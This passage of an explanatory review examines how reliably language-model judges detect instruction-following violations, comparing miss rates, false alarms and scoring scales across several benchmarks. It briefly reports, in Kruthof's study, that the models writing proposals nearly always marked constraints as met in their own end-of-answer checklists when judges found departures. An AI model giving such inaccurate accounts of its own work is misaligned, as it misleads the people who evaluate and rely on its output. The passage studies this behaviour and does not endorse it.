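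Pan and colleagues also compared four judges by type of criterion. Three of the four were less accurate than usual at judging whether a response kept to an assigned role, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding about social context. The team describes format as difficult for all four judges compared with related criteria such as length, though o3-mini was still right about format 84.9% of the time, above its overall average of 81.4%.

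Judges also had different weaknesses. When judging whether a response put things in the required order, GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time and gpt-oss-120b was right 94.7% of the time. A developer who needs to check the order of steps would learn little from either judge's overall average.

Such differences can change a benchmark's results. The team had three judges score the same CFBench responses from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the judges checked whole checklists without explaining their verdicts, the model scored 55% with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 80% with GPT-4o. A more careful procedure narrowed the gap to 12 points. If two developers used different judges, one of two equally good models could appear far better than the other.

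### Agreement with experts when judges flag little

Purpura and colleagues asked two experts to check 250 verdicts by their GPT-4o-mini judge. Agreement was 0.82 between the judge and one expert, 0.83 between the judge and the other, and 0.94 between the two experts. The researchers conclude that the judge is highly reliable. But if these figures are simple shares of matching verdicts, the judge disagreed with each expert about three times as often as the experts disagreed with each other.

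The judge also passed 94% of responses, averaged over eight constraints and seven models. For six of the constraints, including tone, clear purpose and avoiding contradictions, nearly all responses passed. If the experts' sample had the same pass rate, the judge would have found a violation in about 6 of every 100 verdicts and disagreed with an expert on 18. Even if the expert agreed with all 6 findings, the judge would have missed 18 violations, so it would have caught at most 6 of 24.

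The real figure could be much better than that. The team may have chosen a sample with more violations, and the paper does not report how agreement was calculated. If 0.82 is a kappa, the judge did well. A count of the violations the judge caught and missed would show how well it detects them.

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) gives such counts. Models wrote research proposals that had to respect five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget. In some conversations, the user repeatedly pressed for changes, such as making the proposal more novel. Claude Opus 4.6 judged most of the proposals, and GPT-5.4 judged those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both scored adherence to the constraints from 0 to 4. Four volunteers, including Kruthof, also rated a sample without knowing which model had written each proposal.

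The volunteers found a violation in 30 of 109 proposals. The judges gave a score of 2 or lower to only 5 of those 30, and a higher score to 77 of the other 79. The cut-off explains some of the misses, because a score of 3 meant that the proposal had stretched a constraint. Counting 3s as detections would probably have caught more violations and raised more false alarms.

Judgments of individual constraints show the same leniency. Of 486 constraints, the volunteers marked 61 as stretched or violated, while a judge that checked each constraint separately marked 26. The volunteers marked 27 as outright violations, and the judge marked none of them that way. The volunteers may have been too strict in some cases, but they would have to be wrong very often to explain the whole gap.

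Kruthof also used programs to check compliance with 104 of the study's 234 constraints. The programs and the judge agreed on 96.3% of the cases compared, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the verdicts are "satisfied".

GPT-5.4 also scored the same proposals 0.535 points lower on average than Claude Opus 4.6 did. When users pressed for changes, Claude Opus 4.6 marked 7.9% of GPT-5.4's proposals as violating at least one constraint, while GPT-5.4 marked 42.1% of its own proposals that way. Both judges, however, rated models as less compliant under pressure. A judge that is too lenient can therefore still be useful for comparing conditions if it is equally lenient in each.

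### Realistic error rates and unexplained errors

Tests on ordinary responses are the best available evidence of how often judges err in practice, but the samples are often harder than everyday material. Wen and colleagues favoured complex instructions and dropped responses that did not appear in any ranked pair. About 64% of the cases in RubricEval come from AdvancedIF, where He and colleagues kept only prompts that had made a model fail. A developer whose users make simpler requests might see fewer judging errors than occurred in these studies.

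Such tests also make it hard to tell why a judge was wrong. If a judge passes a response that has the wrong tone, it may have overlooked the constraint, failed to find the relevant passage, or judged the tone differently. Ordinary responses differ in many ways, so comparing those a judge got right with those it got wrong rarely isolates the cause.

About a fifth of the IF-RewardBench instructions with a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) come from a benchmark in which the user's request often conflicts with that prompt. The system prompt should take priority, but most judges tended to prefer the response that obeyed the user. On these cases, tau was −0.474 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and −0.568 for GLM-4.6, compared with the 0 expected from guessing. Both judges could have noticed which instruction each response broke but ranked the responses in the wrong order because they put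 the user's request first. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini did better, at 0.161 and 0.211.

*LIFT* tested one possible cause by changing how much of the response the judge saw. People had labelled 305 cases, 78 of them as violations. Each judge saw either the full request and the whole document, or a short request and only the passage the constraint applied to.

| Judge | Text shown | Violations caught (of 78) | False alarms (of 227) |
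|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Whole document | 10 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Relevant passage | 33 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Whole document | 4 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Relevant passage | 49 | 96 |

The results only partly support the study's conclusion that a judge given a long document mostly fails to find the right passage, rather than failing to judge it. Gemma 4 31B still missed 45 violations when given the passage alone. Qwen2.5-32B caught many more violations that way, but it also rejected 42% of the compliant responses, so it may just have become stricter. The short request also left out all the other constraints, which could have helped the judges even if they had no trouble finding the passage.

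In Kruthof's study, the models' claims about their own work may explain some of the judges' leniency. The prompts required models to end with a checklist of the constraints. When a judge found that a proposal had departed from a constraint on the checklist, the model had nearly always marked it as met (223 of 229 cases). The judges read these checklists as part of the whole conversation, while the volunteers saw the proposals without them. The study did not test this explanation by comparing the same judge's verdicts on the same proposals with and without the checklist.

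## Judges tested on deliberately planted violations

Testers who plant violations know exactly what is wrong with each response, which makes a judge's errors easier to explain. In these tests, some judges have caught 99% of the violations and others only one in five. Much of this difference comes from how the testers created the violations and asked the judge for a verdict.

### Polished answers to the wrong instruction

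*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 instructions, each paired with two responses. Only one response follows the instruction, and the judge has to pick it. The researchers suspected that judges favor polished responses, so they made most of the non-compliant responses look better than the compliant ones.

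For example, the instruction might ask for a title for a poem about winter. A weak model suggests a dull title, while a stronger model, given a slightly different instruction, writes a good poem. A judge that checks responses against the instruction should choose the title.

The table shows how often GPT-4 chose correctly, with a simple prompt and with the prompt that had the highest average.

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the non-compliant response | Simple prompt | Best prompt |
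|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference data, filtered and edited by hand | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| Neighbor | 134 | A stronger model's answer to a similar instruction | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote | 76.6% | 89.7% |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to write something attractive but unhelpful or wrong | 76.6% | 72.3% |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers | 75.0% | 83.7% |

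Experts agreed with each other on 94% of the pairs. GPT-4 reached that level on the Natural subset, but averaged only 73% to 83% on the other four subsets, which are adversarial. These scores date from 2023, and current judges would probably come much closer to the experts.

ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs. The selection of pairs helps explain ChatGPT's result. Zeng and colleagues had ChatGPT judge each candidate pair eight times and dropped the pair if most verdicts were right, so ChatGPT could hardly have scored above 50%. They didn't use Llama 2 or Falcon to select pairs, so those models' results are better evidence that polished answers misled judges of that generation.

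Su and colleagues tried to use LLMBar to test their own checking tool and found it unsuitable. They point out that the preferred response may still violate a constraint, and the other response may satisfy every constraint. A correct choice therefore doesn't show that the judge found a violation.

### Good answers made worse

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on a wider range of faults. GPT-4 Turbo wrote answers to several hundred prompts and then altered them in 22 ways, such as misspelling words, changing dates or using the wrong formula. Seventeen graduate students checked whether the changes deserved a lower score. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 379 fail to follow the instruction. Another 516 contain only harmless changes and serve as controls.

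The definition of a miss differs across the three formats. When the judge scores one answer at a time, it misses a violation if it scores the damaged answer no lower than the original. When it compares the two answers, it misses if it doesn't choose the original. When it is given the original as a reference answer, it misses if it gives the damaged answer full marks. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results, as a range where the team tried several prompts.

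| Format | Violations missed | Harmless changes that affected the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Score for one answer | 57–80% | 3–29% |
| Choice between two answers | 59–83% | 7–29% |
| Score for one answer, with a reference | 49% | 37% |

The second column makes the first harder to interpret. With a plain prompt that asked for an explanation and a score, GPT-4 Turbo missed 57% of the violations, the best result for single scores without a reference. Its score changed for the other 43%, but also for 29% of the harmless edits, so some of the changes for violations may have been random variation. With a rubric, it missed 80% of the violations, but its score changed for only 4% of the harmless edits.

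Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simple prompts worked better when judges scored a single answer. But the simple prompt mainly made judges react more often to both violations and harmless changes. They reacted to violations more often than to harmless changes by 14 percentage points with the simple prompt and 16 with the rubric. This comparison is rough, because the harmless changes also came from tasks that didn't test instruction following.

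Llama 3 70B shows the same problem in a more extreme form. When given a reference answer, it missed only 5% of the violations, but it gave full marks to just 13% of the harmlessly altered answers. It marked harshly, so its low miss rate is weak evidence that it noticed the violations.

GPT-4 Turbo's miss rate also depended on the kind of violation.

| Planted violation | Answers | Missed, plain prompt | Missed, with rubric |
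|---|---|---|---|
| Does more than the instruction asks | 50 | 38% | 22% |
| Does less than the instruction asks | 100 | 43% | 92% |
| Ignores the required format or another constraint | 99 | 58% | 74% |
| Ignores the required order | 49 | 59% | 100% |
| Makes a wrong assumption about the instruction | 81 | 85% | 99% |

With the rubric, GPT-4 Turbo caught most additions and almost no omissions. An addition is visible in the response, whereas a judge can find an omission only by checking the response against the instruction. The rubric's scale ran only from 1 to 3, so the judge could also have noticed a fault and thought it too small to lower the score by a whole point. A scale of 1 to 5 helped slightly. The judge's written explanation sometimes mentioned a mistake that didn't change the score, but most violations went undetected even when those cases were counted as detections.

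GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers, planted errors in them and then judged them, which may have affected its results. Claude 3 Opus, which only judged, missed 75% of the instruction-following violations with the plain prompt. Both models are more than two years old.

### Tests with newer judges

*SEQUOR* had four open models judge 2,000 short answers, half written to satisfy a constraint and half to break it.

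| Judge | Violations missed | Compliant answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 1.7% | 15.1% |

All four judges made at least six times as many errors on compliant answers as on violations. The benchmark uses GPT-oss-120B as its judge and passes a response only if it satisfies every active constraint. If the 11.5% of compliant answers marked as violations were all real mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, a model that perfectly followed three constraints would pass 69% of the time (0.885³). The true pass rate is probably higher, since some of the answers labelled compliant may contain accidental violations.

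On VIFBench, most judges erred in the opposite direction. Su and colleagues asked each judge whether a response followed its whole instruction. They published counts for GPT-4.1, and the other figures here are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Violating responses accepted | Compliant responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 7% |
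| Qwen3-Max | 58% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 27% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 29% |

GPT-4.1 accepted 90% of all responses, compliant or not. Many of the violations concern total word count or words per sentence, and the team observed that GPT-4.1 estimates these numbers instead of counting. It had little chance to count, because its output averaged about seven tokens (word fragments) per case.

When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 went from looking far too lenient to looking far too strict on the same responses. It accepted only 41 of the 429 violating responses (10%) but rejected 173 of the 391 compliant ones (44%).

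The judges in CompliBench had a harder task. They read a whole call-centre conversation and the company's guidelines. For each of the agent's turns, they had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it. Yang and colleagues ran each judge four times. The ranges below cover the benchmark's three industries.

| Judge | Violations missed | Errors on compliant turns | Whole conversations right |
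|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5–9% | 8–12% | 49–57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7–13% | 21–27% | 18–26% |
| GLM-5 | 8–14% | 14–21% | 31–33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10–18% | 13–22% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 16–22% | 7–8% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 43–49% | 10–17% | 11–18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73–85% | 43–49% | 0–3% |

Gemini 3 Pro caught more than nine in ten violations but judged every turn correctly in only about half the conversations. The test included only violations that another model had failed to detect. The newest of these judges date from early 2026, so current models may do better.

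Yang and colleagues describe violation detection as the main bottleneck for most models. Their figures support this for GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 all made fewer errors on violations than on compliant turns. The two error rates also aren't directly comparable, because the judge only had to flag a violation, whereas on a compliant turn it also had to name the right guideline, so many errors on compliant turns are not false alarms. When the team reviewed 208 of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns, they found that it had named the wrong guideline in 119. GPT-5's false-alarm rate was therefore probably between 3% and 8%.

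A small reward model from the InternLM family flagged 96% of the violations in the healthcare conversations, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro, but it also flagged 86% of the compliant turns.

TOD-ProcBench has 3,964 customer-service replies, half of them compliant. Ghazarian and colleagues gave six judges the conversation, the next reply and the relevant rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged about 76% of the English replies correctly, and the other five judges about 68% to 73%. The team reports only accuracy, which does not show how many violations the judges missed. Because half the replies are compliant, 76% accuracy means that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 48%, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have missed anywhere from none to nearly half of the violations.

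The prompt may have caused some false alarms. It required judges to reject any reply that was not exactly the next step in the rules, but the compliant replies came from real people, who don't always follow the steps exactly. In the missing-order case described earlier, the rules require the agent to explain the delivery time or resend the goods, but the human agent first asks which item is missing and when the customer expected it. This reply counts as compliant, but a judge that took the prompt literally would reject it.

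### A violation that GPT-5 accepted

In the damaged wheelchair case described earlier, the guideline required a transfer to "a human agent or claims workflow". The automated agent promised to "help you file the claim now" and collected the damage report, evidence and caller's details itself. GPT-5 found no violation. In the explanation published by Yang and colleagues, it wrote that the agent "started a claims workflow, which satisfies the required routing".

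If the guideline means that someone else must take over, GPT-5 overlooked the word "transfer" and accepted a different action with the same purpose. Testing it with a clearer guideline, such as "do not take down claims yourself", would show whether it accepted the action because the purpose was similar or because the wording was unclear.

The team sorted 256 of GPT-5's misses by cause and put 41 in this group. In another 33, GPT-5 overlooked evidence, such as an agent's failure to ask for a document. In the largest group, with 180 misses, GPT-5 matched the agent's turn to the wrong guideline and found that the agent had followed that one.

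A reply from TOD-ProcBench shows how this could happen. A customer asks when an annual fee is due. The rules tell the agent to ask for the customer's account and order numbers, verify the customer's identity, check the subscription and only then give the date and amount. In the violating reply, the agent immediately says that $50 is due on March 1st. That sentence fits the rule about giving the date and amount. To find the violation, a judge has to work out which step the conversation had reached and see that the agent skipped the identity check. A judge is less likely to miss this kind of violation when it receives one constraint at a time and doesn't have to work out which one applies.

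### Why the tests seem to conflict

The four judges in *SEQUOR* were better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance. On ordinary responses, judges were mostly better at confirming compliance. The closest comparison is between GLM-4.6 and its successor, GLM-4.7. On IF-RewardBench, GLM-4.6 missed about 57% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 6% of the satisfied constraints. In *SEQUOR*, GLM-4.7 missed 1.3% of the violations and wrongly flagged 8.9% of the satisfied constraints. The false-alarm rates are similar, so nearly all of the disagreement is in the miss rates. GLM-4.7 may be the better judge, but one new version is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

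One explanation is that a model told to break a constraint breaks it plainly. If so, planted violations should be harder to find when the writer wasn't asked for an obvious one. The other tests fit this prediction. In VIFBench, the model writing the violating responses received an instruction with one constraint left out, so it was not trying to break that constraint, and GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt missed 81% of the cases. In CompliBench, the agent followed an altered guideline, and GPT-5 missed 16% to 22%. GPT-4 Turbo missed more than half of the violations that Doddapaneni and colleagues planted in good answers.

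This is suggestive, but the tests also used different judges, prompts and constraints. Some of VIFBench's violations are large. For example, one response has 239 words where the instruction asks for about 540. A judge may miss even a violation of that size if it guesses the length instead of counting.

A second explanation is the choice of constraints. *SEQUOR* dropped constraints that models tend to satisfy without being asked, such as answering in proper English. It kept a constraint only if at least 70% of the answers written without it violated it. One constraint it kept is "All responses must be snarky." An ordinary polite answer violates this throughout, so the violation would be obvious even if the model had merely forgotten the constraint.

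The number of constraints might matter too. A judge in *SEQUOR* checked one constraint in one answer, while a judge on IF-RewardBench checked a whole list. VIFBench provides weak evidence against this explanation, since GPT-4.1's F1 score showed no clear trend between two and ten constraints. But GPT-4.1 accepted almost everything, so a trend would have been hard to detect.

A fairly cheap experiment could separate the first two explanations. The full benchmark contains 1,400 conversations in which models try to follow constraints from the same pool, and often fail. Testers could take responses from the first turn of these conversations, so that length and context stay comparable, and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. They would then compare GPT-oss-120B's miss rate on three kinds of violation of the same constraints:

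- The model was told to break the constraint.
- The model never saw the constraint.
- The model tried to satisfy the constraint and failed.

If GPT-oss-120B misses about 1% of all three kinds of violation, the choice of constraints explains its success. If it misses 1% of the first kind and 40% of the third, the instruction to break the constraint made the violations easier to find. People could also rate how obvious each violation is. If obviousness alone explains the differences in miss rate, the model should miss about the same share of each kind when people rate the violations as equally obvious.

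The false alarms need a separate check, in which people reread the roughly 115 answers that were labelled compliant but that GPT-oss-120B rejected. If most of them did break their constraints, the judge's false-alarm rate would fall sharply. Those that did would also be natural violations that the judge caught, though they wouldn't show how many others it missed.

The first explanation seems likely to account for part of the gap, because judges missed so many planted violations in the other tests. How much the choice of constraints contributes is unknown.

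### From planted violations to everyday error rates

Planting violations can give testers good evidence that a judge missed a specific change, especially when the judge scores the response both with and without that change. If the score stays the same after testers remove a required step from the answer, the judge did not take the missing step into account. Testers can use repeated runs and harmless edits to measure how much of any change in the score is random.

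These tests can't show how often violations occur in practice, because the testers chose how many to plant and of what kind. Yang and colleagues replaced 30% of the guidelines in each workflow, but real agents might break 3% of them, and different ones. A judge's overall miss rate also depends on the mixture of violations. With the rubric, GPT-4 Turbo missed 22% of the answers that did too much and 92% of those that did too little. At those rates, it would miss 29% of real violations if nine in ten did too much and the rest did too little, and 85% if the proportions were reversed.

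The proportion of a judge's rejections that are correct also depends on how many responses violate their instructions. With the step-by-step prompt on VIFBench, 69% of GPT-4.1's rejections were correct, but more than half of the responses in that test violate their instructions. If only 50 of 1,000 responses did, GPT-4.1 would, at the same error rates, catch 45 of them and wrongly reject about 420 compliant responses, so only about one rejection in ten would be correct.

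A developer can use planted violations to estimate how often a judge misses violations in everyday use. People label a random sample of real responses and count the violations of each kind. The developer then weights the judge's miss rate on each kind of planted violation by how common that kind is in the sample. The estimate will be too low if the planted violations are easier to spot than the real ones, so the developer should also test the judge on some of the real violations.

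## Whether scores follow the degree of violation

A judge may notice that a response broke its instructions and still give it a score that does not reflect how badly. This matters whenever a developer uses the score itself, for example as a reward in training or to decide which responses a person should review. Three questions need separate answers:

1. Do scores fall as violations grow?
2. Are the steps between scores large enough to tell apart?
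3. Does the pass mark sit in the right place?

Suppose five responses break none, one, two, three and all four of an instruction's constraints, like the water notices described earlier. A judge scores them out of 10:

| Constraints broken | Score | Drop from the compliant response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |

For the first question, a tester can compute Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers. The violations have ranks 1 to 5. Equal drops share the average of their ranks, so the drops have ranks 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 5. The correlation is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

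The steps between scores are much less satisfactory. The first and third violations don't lower the score at all, while the fourth lowers it by three points. Even the one-point step between one violation and two may be hard to detect if the judge's scores vary from run to run. If they average 9 and 8 with a standard deviation of 1, the response with two violations will get the higher score in about one comparison in four. Averaging nine runs for each response reduces this to about one in fifty. More runs won't separate the compliant response from the one with a single violation, because both average 9.

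With a pass mark of 6, this judge accepts the response that breaks three constraints. With a pass mark of 9, it still accepts the response that breaks one, so a developer can't use it to accept only fully compliant responses. A different judge might give the five responses 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Those scores are evenly spaced and have a perfect rank correlation with the degree of violation, but a pass mark of 6 would still lead the judge to reject all five responses, including the compliant one.

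Much of the evidence on these questions comes from judges that scored the general quality of essays or answers, with no list of constraints to check. Their results show how scores can go wrong, but not how often they do when judges check whether instructions were followed.

### Credit for partial compliance

The simplest graded scale has one level between compliance and violation. Lee and colleagues used one in MCJudgeBench, which covers instruction following directly. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, answer 141 instructions from two earlier benchmarks, because a stronger model would have made too few mistakes. People labelled the 653 constraints in these instructions "yes", "partial" or "no". Seven judges, all from early 2026 or before, then assigned the same labels using a prompt that told them to be strict.

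The table gives results with the models' reasoning switched on where possible. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the 33 partial cases count as much as the 555 satisfied ones. The last two columns give the share of verdicts that changed after irrelevant edits. The bottom row is calculated for a judge that always answers "yes".

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed when the response was reworded | Changed when the prompt was rearranged |
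|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.858 | 0.598 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (no reasoning) | 0.853 | 0.529 | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.848 | 0.603 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.836 | 0.569 | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.828 | 0.637 | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.809 | 0.616 | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (no reasoning) | 0.770 | 0.441 | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Always "yes" | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% | 0% |

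Accuracy is nearly useless here. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-4B and, with reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite beat a judge that always answers "yes", each by less than one percentage point. Macro-F1 shows that all seven judges did detect some failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest macro-F1, 0.637. If its F1 for satisfied constraints was about 0.9, its F1 for the other two labels averaged only about 0.5.

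Partial compliance was by far the hardest label for judges. Most judges marked partial cases "yes" more often than "partial". These cases make up 33 of the 98 constraints that the responses failed in some way, so a judge that marks them "yes" misses up to a third of the failures, even if it detects every outright violation.

Some of these errors may come from debatable labels. One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The first sentence of the response complies, but the second is "A fox hops near a lone tree." The annotators labeled the response "no", although "partial" would be defensible. Three annotators agreed closely on a shared tenth of the data (Fleiss' kappa of 0.88), but that tenth would contain only about three partial cases, so the kappa is weak evidence that people agree on what counts as partial compliance.

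Counting broken constraints can also exaggerate a violation. In another case, the response had to give a game's age rating and then explain it, but the whole response was "R-rated". Because the explanation was missing, the annotators marked three constraints as violated: giving an explanation, keeping it under 50 characters, and keeping it free of emotion. A judge that treated this as one mistake would disagree with two of those labels.

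To test whether the judges' verdicts were stable, Lee and colleagues replaced a few words in the responses or reordered independent sentences. People checked whether each edit preserved the labels, and 201 of 282 edited responses passed. The judges kept at least 92% of their verdicts. But the edits were deliberately small, because larger ones could have changed whether a response complied.

Lee and colleagues report that these edits generally changed verdicts less than running the judge again at a higher temperature. The two figures are not comparable, because the one for repeated runs counts a constraint if any of five verdicts differed. In pairwise comparisons of verdicts, rewording changed verdicts more often than repetition did in six of the eleven judge settings. Edits to the response or the prompt usually corrected verdicts about as often as they made them wrong, which suggests that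 many of the unstable verdicts concerned borderline cases.

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but it did not always make their verdicts more consistent. With reasoning, the share of constraints on which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave differing verdicts across five runs rose from 2.9% to 14.1%.

### Stretched and violated constraints

Kruthof used a longer scale for research proposals. A proposal gets 4 if it fully respects every hard constraint, 3 if it stretches a constraint without violating any, 2 if it violates one, 1 if it violates two and 0 if it violates three or more. The score therefore depends on whether the judge calls a failure "stretched" or "violated".

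A judge that checked each constraint separately found 470 failures in the study and marked 450 as "stretched" and 20 as "violated". The volunteers, who read a sample of the proposals, found 106 failures and marked 59 as "violated". Because these counts come from different samples, the constraints that both checked give a better comparison. Of the 27 that the volunteers marked as violated, the judge marked 21 as satisfied and six as stretched, which suggests that it mainly overlooked violations rather than understating them.

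A judge can fail to mark down even a large violation. In one published case, the brief for a study of measles outbreaks excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a proposal that set the limit at 1,000, a tenth of what the brief required. Claude Opus 4.6 still gave it a 3, the score for a proposal that violates nothing.

The judges' scores still fell when the volunteers' scores did, but by less. The volunteers' average fell from 3.69 for proposals written in a single turn to 2.59 for those written after repeated pressure to improve them, a drop of 1.11 before rounding. The judges' average for the same 67 proposals fell by only 0.42. A developer who used the judges' scores would correctly conclude that pressure reduced compliance but would underestimate the effect by more than half.

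The volunteers' drop is also inexact. In the same set of 55 proposals, the strictest volunteer marked 86 violations and another marked 31. Kruthof used the median of three ratings, which limits any one person's influence, but a stricter or more lenient group would have produced a different drop.

### Tests with more levels

Dev and colleagues tested judges on essays generated to deserve each score from 1 to 6. The judges rated the essays' quality, not whether they followed an instruction. Their scores correlated strongly with the target scores, from 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.96 for GPT-4o. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the exact target score to only 58% of the essays and GPT-4o to 77%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick fell in between.

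The average errors show that nearly all the misses were by one point. GPT-4o, for example, missed the target on 22.6% of the essays and had an average error of 0.226 points across all of them, so every miss must have been by one point. Such errors hardly affect a correlation across six levels, but they would matter a lot if the pass mark lay between two neighbouring scores.

The generated essays may also have been unusually easy to score, because the automatic check that each one fitted its target score probably removed borderline essays. When the same four judges repeatedly scored ten student essays, their average errors ranged from 0.4 to 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 on the generated essays. Ten essays allow only a rough comparison, but it suggests that the judges may be less accurate on ordinary responses.

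Eigler and colleagues defined levels of damage that also test whether scores follow the order of severity, but they applied them to automatic measures of text quality, not to language-model judges. Their results show that a measure can agree somewhat with people and still fail a graded test.

BLEU scores a text by the word sequences it shares with a correct reference text. On Czech answers, BLEU with sequences of up to four words had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings. Its correlation with the damage levels ranged from −0.30 to 0.03, depending on which model had written the damaged answers and how Eigler and colleagues had prompted it. A positive value here means that scores fell as damage grew. For chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.53.

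In the Eiffel Tower example used earlier to illustrate the damage levels, BLEU gives the false sentence a higher score than the correct paraphrase. The reference is "The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1889." The false version ending in "1892" has five four-word sequences, and four of them also occur in the reference. The correct paraphrase, "Paris's Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", has three, and only one occurs in the reference.

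A language model that scores responses by their meaning may not make this mistake, but a judge given a reference answer could be misled by the same cue. A ladder that includes a thorough paraphrase at the compliant end would reveal the problem.

### Narrow ranges and rating scales

Judges often use only part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took 5,000 prompts from a general preference dataset, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. Twelve open models scored each response separately, ten times on each of two scales. Two of the stronger judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, and preferred responses often got more than 8.

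The table shows how three of the judges scored the two responses in each pair. GPT-4 decided which response was preferred. A rejected response may deserve a high score, since it may have lost to a slightly better one. The number of ties is stronger evidence of a problem.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
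| Llama 3.3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A wider scale reduced ties for all three judges, but it helped only Llama 3.3 70B. Its ties fell by 15 percentage points, while its correct orderings rose by 11 points and its wrong ones by 4. InternLM2.5 20B's ties fell by 35 points, but they became correct and wrong orderings in almost equal numbers, about what random guessing would produce.

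Wen and colleagues suggest that finer scales might suit style constraints better than yes-or-no verdicts. Extra levels can help only if the judge detects differences that the coarser scale can't express. Otherwise, they add noise that readers may mistake for information.

The narrow range is a bigger problem because scores also vary from run to run. The most consistent judges in Girrbach and colleagues' test gave a response its most common score in 70% to 80% of runs, while the least consistent did so in 40% to 50%. If most scores lie between 7 and 9, a random change of one point covers half that range. These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier that were judging general preferences, so a current judge with an explicit list of constraints may well do better.

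A scale's numerical range can affect a judge's scores even when every scale allows equally fine distinctions. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items covered tasks such as rating toxicity and summary quality, but not instruction following. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so a rater who would give 85 out of 100 could give 4.25 out of 5.

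The researchers measured absolute agreement, which falls if the judges score consistently higher or lower than people, even if both rank the items in the same order. Agreement between the average judge and the average person was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The differences are small, and the best scale varied by task. It was 0–10 for chatbot answers from MT-Bench. Each task had only 25 items in this comparison, so the results are weak evidence for preferring the 0–5 scale when judging constraints.

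Scores do not convert neatly between scales. Li and colleagues rescaled each judge's scores from three scales to the same range and measured how well they agreed. Agreement averaged 0.95 on toxicity and 0.74 on MT-Bench answers, where the small model Mistral 7B averaged 0.48. A developer who moves from a five-point scale to a ten-point scale therefore can't simply double the pass mark.

### Severity and the pass mark

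Two judges can rank responses in the same order but differ in severity, meaning how low they tend to score. If they use the same pass mark, the more severe judge rejects more responses.

In Kruthof's study, only a score of 4 counted as full compliance, and 84.5% of the scores for proposals written under pressure were either 3 or 4. A small difference in how strictly judges score could therefore change the result for many proposals. GPT-5.4 scored about half a point below Claude Opus 4.6 on average, but the gap depended on which model had written the proposals: it was 0.27 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Correcting every score by the average gap would overcorrect the scores for Llama's proposals and undercorrect those for Sonnet's.

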